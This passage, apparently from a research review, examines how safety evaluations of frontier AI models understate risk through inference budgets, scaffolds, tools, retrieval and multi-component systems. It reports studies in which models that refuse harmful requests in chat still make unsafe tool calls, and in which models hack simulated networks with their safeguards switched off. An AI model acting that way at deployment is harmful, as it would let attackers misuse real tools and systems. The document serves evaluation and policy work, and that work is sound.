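A company marked "not mentioned" may still have done such testing, but without a report of it, readers can't judge how much to trust a low score from any of these five companies.

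The number of attempts makes the results of the other three hard to compare. If a model solves a task 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23 per cent for 5 attempts, 46 per cent for 12 and 92 per cent for 50. The right number depends on the actor. Someone trying to break into a network can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and keep trying if it hasn't, but someone with fifty recipes for a dangerous substance may have no safe way to find out which one is correct.

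Averaging results over several runs hides how much a user can gain by trying repeatedly. In Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, for example, the result on problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad is an average over eight runs. That is a sensible measure for a student who asks once, but an average on a hacking task would understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

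In its tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind also compared two ways of dividing about 32 hours: 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. This is useful because an actor with a limited budget faces the same choice between many short attempts and a few long ones.

The disclosures give the least detail about the kind of testing Adler wanted. Removing a model's refusals shows what it will do when it doesn't refuse, but not how much more capable someone could make it by training it on a dangerous task. OpenAI's "custom" training might have included training on dangerous tasks, but the only example in the comparison is a version without the usual refusals.

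All eight of these models are at least a year old, and newer documents aren't necessarily more detailed. Mowshowitz complained that Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only a brief summary of its frontier safety tests. Google reported that the model reached several warning levels, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google also reported gains in machine-learning research, but by Mowshowitz's account it gave no details of the results and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold in that area. An outsider who doesn't know the scaffold and the budget can't tell whether a more patient user could have made the model consistent.

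*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from March 2025, also found that leading developers rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Signatories of the EU Code must now compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited" in their Model Reports. The AI Office receives the full comparison, while the public gets at most a summary.

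## The view that the finished system must be assessed too

A developer could find the best scaffold, fine-tune its model on dangerous tasks and spend heavily on inference, and still miss some risks. These risks depend on things the developer never sees, such as a customer's private data, another company's software or what a user plans to do with an answer. People who take the third view therefore want someone to assess the finished system as well.

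In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models typically looks at dangers that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. McDermid and colleagues call the older approach downstream safety and the newer one upstream safety.

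### The same email from a colleague or a criminal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a user asks a model to write an email telling an accountant, by name, that a project is due today and that the files are behind a link. The same email could be ordinary work correspondence from a colleague linking to the files, or the start of a break-in by a criminal linking to a fake login page. Because the model has no access to the page behind the link, it could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

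Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This seems right. The email is an unusually favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because the harmless and harmful requests look the same. It is much easier to infer the purpose of a request for working code to attack a named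 bank, although a security tester hired by the bank might make the same request.

The example also doesn't quite show that someone should test the finished system, because the criminal assembles it and won't submit it for assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They would use testing before release mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

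Proponents of this view also want outsiders to lead the testing, because developers have an incentive not to find out how dangerous their models can be made. A developer that builds a powerful hacking system from its own model may discover that the system works and that it cannot prevent others from building one. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that criminals could use for hacking.

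Some of their judgments are out of date. In 2024 they rated open models that find software flaws as a low marginal risk. More than two years later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

### How safe parts can make an unsafe system

The case for testing the whole system is stronger when its builder means no harm and would want to know the results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of disaster research showing that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

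A model that passes its safety tests in a chat window and then gains access to a payment system is in a similar position. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, including one that starts a wire transfer and one that changes a student's grade. They wrote a chat version and a tool version of each harmful request, then calculated:

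divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all harmful requests refused in chat

The result ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75 per cent of the harmful requests in chat. Command R's figure was low because the model used a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but the call was unsafe every time it did.

The tool versions also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and policies the same and still found that adding tools changed how safely the models behaved, though it tested only one simulated financial setting.

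The models Gupta and colleagues tested are well below the frontier, but *Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, reports the same kind of failure in six frontier models. The wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer can write for a model) changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer can test typical system prompts, but not the ones customers have yet to write.

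Documents can weaken a model's protections too. Many companies connect a model to a searchable store of files, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly without the articles and 83 per cent with them, while Phi-4-14B went from 10 to 41 per cent. When the articles were on the same topic but lacked the answer, two models gave slightly more correct answers than with no articles and three gave fewer.

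This research also partly supports the standard model test. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that models ranked in mostly the same order with and without documents, and concluded that the model that is safest without them will probably be safest with them. Phi-4-14B fits this pattern in the results of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, but Qwen-2.5-7B went from third safest of the five on its own to least safe once it had the answers. Testing the model alone is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models, but a poor guide to how often the finished system will give harmful answers.

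The underlying logic is simple enough to write down. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses cl(A) for everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the abilities in the set A. Suppose r is the ability to read confidential files, s is the ability to send messages outside the company, and leaking the files, f, requires both. Then:

cl({r}) = {r}

cl({s}) = {s}

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

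An agent that can only read and an agent that can only send can leak information when they work together. An evaluator who tests each agent separately will find no way for either to leak anything.

Spera acknowledges that the observation is old in computer security and that the counterexample is deliberately minimal. In 900 records of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several abilities at once. This suggests such combinations are common in ordinary tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. Spera has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the proposed method of checking for these combinations.

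*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. It adds that a monitor that could read everything every agent sees would help, but a practical obstacle is that the agents may belong to different organisations with their own safety measures.

### Capability that comes from outside the model

In a related argument, Goemans and colleagues define "non-model gains" as improvements in capability that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training, and distinguish three kinds.

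| Kind of gain | Where it comes from | What the group suggests besides better model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation while the model works on a task | Rules for the organisation, possibly monitoring by cloud companies |
| Systems gain | Scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow use | Rules for the organisation, the system and its agents |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment that the developer and its testers don't have | Monitoring after release, tests designed with national security authorities |

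One system can benefit from several of these at once. For example, a hacking agent might use a scaffold to learn to recognise software flaws, then use more inference compute to search many databases and try many attacks.

Asset gain is the hardest for a developer to measure. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of an unpublished flaw in a common internet router. The developer asks its model to break into the router, but the model fails because it can't find a way in. The agency gives the same model a description of the flaw, and the model writes a working attack. The developer's result was accurate for anyone without the description. A better scaffold would have changed that result only if it had helped the model find the flaw itself.

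Goemans and colleagues give similar examples, including classified weapons procedures and data on enhanced pathogens, but these are hypothetical. They say the size of the effect is hard to estimate because the material is secret. They cite earlier research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, but that research doesn't show how much any particular secret file would add.

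Few organisations hold such assets, which limits the problem. Developers can also work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted material, though the results may not apply to other secret data. More cheaply, they could give the model a description of a recently published flaw that was absent from its training data and see how much the description helps.

According to Goemans and colleagues, governance based on testing the model can fail in three ways:

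- **Elicitation failure:** the developer can't bring out the capabilities that later users will.
- **Mitigation failure:** the developer finds a dangerous capability but can't adequately protect against it.
- **Overhang cost:** the expected harm from missing a capability grows. An overlooked improvement matters more if the model is already close to a dangerous level.

The group concentrates on elicitation failure and expects future systems to make it worse. For instance, some models may keep learning while people use them. The developer would then have tested an earlier version of the model, and the customer's version could have lost part of its safety training.

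They first suggest that developers improve their testing by watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new scaffolds, retesting released models when better methods appear, and trying to forecast future gains. They then propose several additions.

Under system governance, a company whose product makes a model much more capable would take on some of the model developer's safety work. The maker of an exceptionally strong coding agent, for example, would test the agent for dangerous capabilities and add its own protections. The developer would help by explaining what its tests covered and where they fell short.

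Entity governance applies to the organisation as a whole. It could require a safety committee, channels for reporting concerns, or an extra review before a company releases a product that reasons for longer. Stricter versions would require some companies to register or obtain authorisation. Agent governance would limit what AI agents can access and give each one an identifier, so that people can trace its actions. As a last line of defence, the group recommends measures outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

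Brundage and colleagues give a further reason to look at the whole organisation. An auditor can be right about a company's public chatbot and still miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. A company may also secure its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without any of the protections the auditor had checked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, but they concede that the two most thorough of their four proposed levels of audit aren't yet feasible.

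Goemans and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in entity governance. It can turn into form-filling or favour established companies that can afford the paperwork. It also works poorly for open-weight models, where there may be no single organisation to hold responsible.

### Cascades, and what application tests can find

A finished product may contain components from several companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the process in which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. They imagine a workplace support chatbot whose user writes that he is feeling overwhelmed:

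1. A company database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
2. An outside AI service reads the combined text and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
3. The classification triggers a crisis plan, which the company's server passes to an open-weight language model.
4. The model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file.

The system has turned a passing remark about stress into an official case, even though each component might pass its own test. The database found relevant messages, the classifier responded to a worrying set of them, and the language model wrote a suitable reply to the crisis described in its instructions.

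A test of the language model alone would not cover anything before the last step. A test of the whole chatbot might not reveal the problem either, if the tester's account had no late-night messages in the database. Even a tester who saw the needless report might not be able to tell which component caused it.

Neumann and Singh argue that both kinds of test can miss feedback loops, components that switch on only for certain inputs, effects that build up over repeated calls, and behaviour that appears only when particular components interact. Agents that choose their tools as they work make this harder, because nobody can list all the combinations in advance. Each company also sees only the part it manages. Neumann and Singh's proposed remedy, tracing data and changes across company boundaries, is a research programme, and they don't measure how often cascades cause harm.

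Application-level testing is closer to everyday practice. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Singapore's government technology agency tried on two chatbots before their public release. The team first chose the harms that mattered for a public body, such as political content that could make the government seem biased. A maker of aircraft parts might worry more about wrong technical answers.

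The testers then sent hostile prompts to the complete application, including any filters, and calculated the share of safe responses. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying known attack techniques to the basic set. The testers found problems early enough for the developers to address them before release.

These tests simulate a user with average or reasonable knowledge who tries common attacks, so an expert might still succeed against an application that scores well. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark, and they note that a low score doesn't necessarily make an application unfit for release, since a login requirement, for example, could deter abuse. Their method doesn't examine the application's internal workings, so it can reveal a bad answer without revealing its cause, one of the gaps Neumann and Singh describe. It still gives a deployer useful evidence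 before launch.

### Whether to move the assessment or add to it

Goh and colleagues warn that their approach could inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier developers. They want application tests to complement the developers' own tests. Supporters of system-level assessment differ on how much of the evaluation they would leave to the developer.

| Work | What would remain at the level of the model | What would happen elsewhere |
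|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Tests for early warning, led by third parties | Most defences against misuse |
| Goemans and colleagues | Developers' tests, with better elicitation and repeated after release | Tests by companies whose systems greatly extend a model's capability |
| Neumann and Singh | Existing model tests | Audits that follow interactions across companies |
| Goh and colleagues | Rigorous tests by frontier developers | Tests of each application by the organisation behind it |

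Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to shifting assessment from the model to the finished system, but they don't call model testing useless, and they think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses. Kroll and colleagues describe model-focused audits as unvalidated rituals, yet accept that good model-level results are necessary.

Leaving all the testing to deployers would also be wasteful. If a model can give dangerous advice without any additions, thousands of deployers would have to repeat a test that the developer could run once, probably with more expertise and better access. Deployers are better placed to test their own databases, permissions and system prompts. Products like Composer 2 are harder cases, because the downstream company has changed the model itself and the original developer may know little about the result.

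### How many systems would need assessment

The main objection to assessing finished systems is that there are far too many of them, each with different risks, and that overlapping oversight would spread resources thin. Goemans and colleagues would therefore concentrate on the few systems that significantly extend a model's capabilities, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. Existing law, such as the rules on product liability and data protection, would continue to cover the rest.

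The number of prominent systems looks manageable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only four had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports that audits of systems and organisations aren't common. Regulators could ask for many more evaluations and still leave out most apps built on language models.

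But a list of popular products may leave out the most capable ones, and it won't include a criminal group's private scaffold. Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the relevant companies will be difficult. The search is also partly circular, because someone has to test a system to learn whether it extends the model's capabilities. A regulator would need a quick first test, or a rough sign such as the system's purpose or the amount of inference compute it uses.

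Selecting systems by capability would also miss many of the failures described above. The workplace chatbot does nothing that other AI systems can't do, and a bank's assistant doesn't need frontier abilities to make a transfer it would have refused to discuss in chat. For systems like these, the most realistic check is probably for the deployer to test them with the real tools, documents and instructions.

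## How much capability extra inference compute adds

Inference compute can be the easiest downstream addition to make, because a user can raise the token budget and let a model keep working without training it or giving it new tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much this helps.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The oldest models were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, from early 2026. They also reused data from two AISI cyber evaluations, one covering ten models and the other five. The token limit per attempt was between 5 million and 30 million on the five main benchmarks, and 50 million or 100 million on the cyber evaluations.

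All six models used the same simple scaffold. It replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary when the text grew too long, and it let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. If a model submitted the same answer three times in a row, a second AI model ended the attempt.

Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether its answer was correct or how many points it had earned. In the cyber evaluations, the model was always told when it had succeeded.

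### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve shows how a model's score rises as its token budget grows. For N attempts, the study defines it as:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

Here sᵢ is the best score attempt i reaches. On most of the benchmarks, this is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The bracket equals 1 if the attempt reached that score within t tokens, and 0 otherwise.

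Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 400,000 tokens, one after 3 million and one after 20 million, and the evaluator stops the other two at 50 million. The model's success rate is 20 per cent at 1 million tokens, 40 per cent at 10 million and 60 per cent at 50 million. The two unfinished attempts might have succeeded at 60 million tokens, or might never have succeeded, so 60 per cent is only a lower bound on its success rate with more compute.

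When more inference compute doesn't improve performance, a better scaffold still might, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily show the model's limit. On four of the five main benchmarks, more than 90 per cent of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped those attempts much.

McFadyen and colleagues took the scores for small budgets, at the low end of the curve, from the early part of long attempts. METR points out that these scores match those from separate short runs only if the agent doesn't plan around its budget. An agent that knew it had to stop at 1 million tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner, in which case the curve would overstate the benefit of the larger budget.

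### Where the extra tokens helped

The study compared each benchmark's usual budget with its own much larger one. Where published budgets varied, it used the highest.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
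| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath average is based on only 12 tasks and hides large differences between models. The HealthBench result is clearer, with all six models levelling off within the usual budget and gaining almost nothing from having more than 600 times as much.

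The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million. Readers need to know the original budget to judge how much capability a test missed, but 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

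Extra compute mattered most clearly in hacking. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a hidden piece of text. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks of this kind only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

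AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. Its estimates imply that a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for severe harm.

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million. But the study counts a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, since a model can meet it even if the last doubling of the budget added only 0.3 points. A rising curve shows that the evaluator stopped early, but the slope is needed to judge how much difference more tokens would make.

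Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while most of the later ones kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss more capability with each generation. AISI estimates that, across models from the past year, the length of cyber tasks they can complete grew about 60 per cent faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that length doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

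### One long attempt or ten short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them for one long attempt (serial scaling) or for ten separate attempts of 1 million each (parallel scaling). A long attempt gives the model time to explore and fix mistakes, while separate attempts give it a fresh start if it goes wrong early.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at a task with ten short attempts that used the same total budget. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any one of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of solved tasks from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, it raised the share only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split.

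The largest gain was on HealthBench, where the share of answers above a set score rose from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent. Some of this gain may not be real, because an AI model graded the answers and its scores often differed from those of two stronger graders. According to the study, these errors cancel out on average. But if only the best of ten answers counts, one overly generous grade is enough to turn a failure into a success.

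An attacker can sometimes have a much better chance of success with many short attempts than with one long one. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. An attacker could instead spend the 50 million tokens on 25 attempts of 2 million each, which would give about a 72 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

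The 5 per cent could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In that case, repeating the short attempts would add nothing. Evaluators need results for individual tasks to tell these cases apart. For The Last Ones, which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, dividing a budget into many short attempts would probably waste money.

### One threshold at two budgets

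AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. At 80 per cent reliability, AISI estimates that the frontier time horizon for cyber tasks is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a regulator required stronger protections once the horizon reached 8 hours. The same frontier would be 6 hours below the limit in the first test and 6 hours above it in the second. If the horizon grows at a steady rate between the two points on a logarithmic scale, then:

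horizon ≈ 2 hours × (token budget ÷ 2.5 million)^0.65

By this formula, the frontier crosses 8 hours at about 21 million tokens. An evaluator who used 20 million, eight times AISI's smaller budget, would still conclude that the frontier was below the limit.

The larger budget isn't very expensive for a single attempt. Falcon Internet, a vendor's blog, gives list prices for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the prices are $4 and $20. An agent rereads much of its conversation at every step, so suppose that 95 per cent of the tokens are input and 5 per cent are output, with no discount for repeated input. Astra then costs:

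0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $50 = $12 per million tokens

AISI's reported costs suggest that this figure is too high. A typical run of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Discounts for repeated input may explain much of the difference. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI paid $1.19 for a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

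| Basis for the price | Per million tokens | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, list price | $12.00 | $30 | $600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, list price | $4.80 | $12 | $240 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, typical AISI run | $2.30 | $6 | $115 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI run | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.60 |

These token prices aren't adjusted for differences in ability, and AISI estimated the 2-hour and 14-hour horizons from earlier models. But even at the highest price, the difference between the two sides of the regulator's limit is only $570 per attempt, less than the $1,000 that Noam Brown suggested developers should consider.

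The exact number of hours is less certain. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes a person 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is beyond the range AISI tested. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The results at the smaller budget don't clearly show that the models are under the 8-hour limit either. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to results across the whole set, so failures on shorter tasks can pull it down. A regulator who looked at the long tasks might reasonably decide that these models had already exceeded the limit.

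### What an attacker could gain

A test in which the model is told when it is right is fairly realistic for hacking, where success is usually easy to see. McFadyen and colleagues say the same of other tasks where something outside the model can check an answer, for example by running a program or verifying a formal proof. Such a test is less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer raised their success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether models eventually succeeded.

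Even the results without feedback are generous, because the group counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. A user who can't check the answers has to choose one, and success rates fell on most benchmarks when the group counted only the first or last answer.

In a 2024 paper cited by METR, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that when answers can't be checked automatically, choosing the most common one (majority voting) stops helping after several hundred attempts. Voting did not help OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on biology tests. Extra compute may therefore help someone planning a biological attack less than it helps a hacker.

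Extra inference compute may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger inference budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive security work. This is weak evidence of a general advantage for attackers, because the comparison uses only one benchmark for each side.

The most demanding recent test is Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so extra working time doesn't reliably make up for a weaker model. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

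AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, since a larger budget or a better scaffold might improve it. But the models might do worse against a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

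As prices fall, more people will be able to afford runs that now require large budgets. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the cost of running one set of evaluations has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a $600 attempt would cost about $8 one year later. The figure comes from a general index of AI performance and may not apply to the hardest hacking tasks. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

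### How far the curves rise

In AISI's study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added 3 points, going from 50 million to 1.6 billion tokens would add 15 points. At $12 per million tokens, the maximum cost of an attempt would rise 32-fold, from $600 to $19,200. A state agency could easily pay that for an important target, but most beginners couldn't.

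The gains may shrink before then. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but each tenfold increase helped less at the largest budgets than at smaller ones. At the largest budgets, extending a run no longer improved results faster than repeated independent attempts would.

More inference compute can make up for only part of a gap in training. MIRI estimates that matching a model trained with ten times as much compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute. Larger models also gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, so substituting inference compute for training probably works least well on the most dangerous tasks.

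To find out how far the curves rise, evaluators would need tasks that take experts days or weeks, with measurements of how long people took to complete them. They could run several generations of models on these tasks at 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion tokens, and keep raising the budget until doubling it again added almost nothing. Budgets of this size are now realistic. AISI cites tests by the research organisation Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software.

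Evaluators should repeat some runs with a stronger scaffold, to see whether a plateau comes from the model or from the software around it. In other runs, they should tell the model its budget at the start, withhold feedback and score only its final answer. This would show how much of the gain from extra compute remains for someone who can't check the results.

AISI is also trying to predict results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. The best test would be to publish a prediction of a new model's results at 1 billion tokens, then run the model and compare. If such predictions were accurate over several generations of models, evaluators could reserve the longest runs for models close to a threshold.

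## How much scaffolds and tools add

A good scaffold can raise a model's score without using more tokens, and sometimes with fewer. Researchers have tried to express effects in a common unit so that they can compare additions as different as a web browser and a better prompt.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model as much as the addition does:

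compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model that receives the addition. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the addition.

One of their cases is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write several candidate solutions, test them and build on the most promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI hadn't published the training compute of either model, but common estimates were about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so:

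(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10²⁴) = 10

Since GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4, the gain was more than 10. However, LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute as asking the model once, so the scaffold's design accounts for only part of the gain.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could use a translator.

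These figures don't apply to current models. An addition can help a large model more or less than a small one, and Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the scale of the original experiment. Developers have since trained models to do much of what the additions of 2023 did, such as reasoning in steps and using tools, so those additions would now help less. And a language model with no tools can't do many of today's agent tasks, however much compute is used to train it, so C′ doesn't exist for those tasks.

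### The same models in different scaffolds

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds directly. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and science. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Most benchmarks have results for both a scaffold built for that benchmark and a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

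In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. The group estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. It could reduce an attacker's cost for a task from $1,000 to $10.

Most of the specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets a model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. The effect also varied between models. On GAIA, another benchmark, a specialist research scaffold helped some models and made others worse.

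Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores came from scaffolds and how much from models. The benchmark and the run's cost alone explained about 52 per cent of the variation. Once these were accounted for, knowing which scaffold was used improved the prediction of scores more than knowing which model was used.

This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The sample contains frontier models from several years but no very weak models, which even a good scaffold might not help much. Stronger models also tend to cost more to run, so accounting for cost first may have removed some of the difference between models.

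The evidence on rankings is more directly useful to evaluators. The group used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scaffolds rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in reverse. It can be converted into the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order:

share in the same order = (1 + τ) ÷ 2

On GAIA, about 58 per cent of model pairs kept their order when the scaffold changed (Kendall's τ = 0.17), not much more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, mostly stayed the same. An evaluator who tests every model in one scaffold can therefore pick the wrong model as the most capable, even though the comparison looks fair.

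Most of the comparisons use the same general scaffold as their baseline. If that scaffold is poor, the others will look better than they are. Some of the specialist scaffolds may also be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they wouldn't help with other tasks. The data can't show which part of a scaffold produced a gain or whether scaffolds are improving over time.

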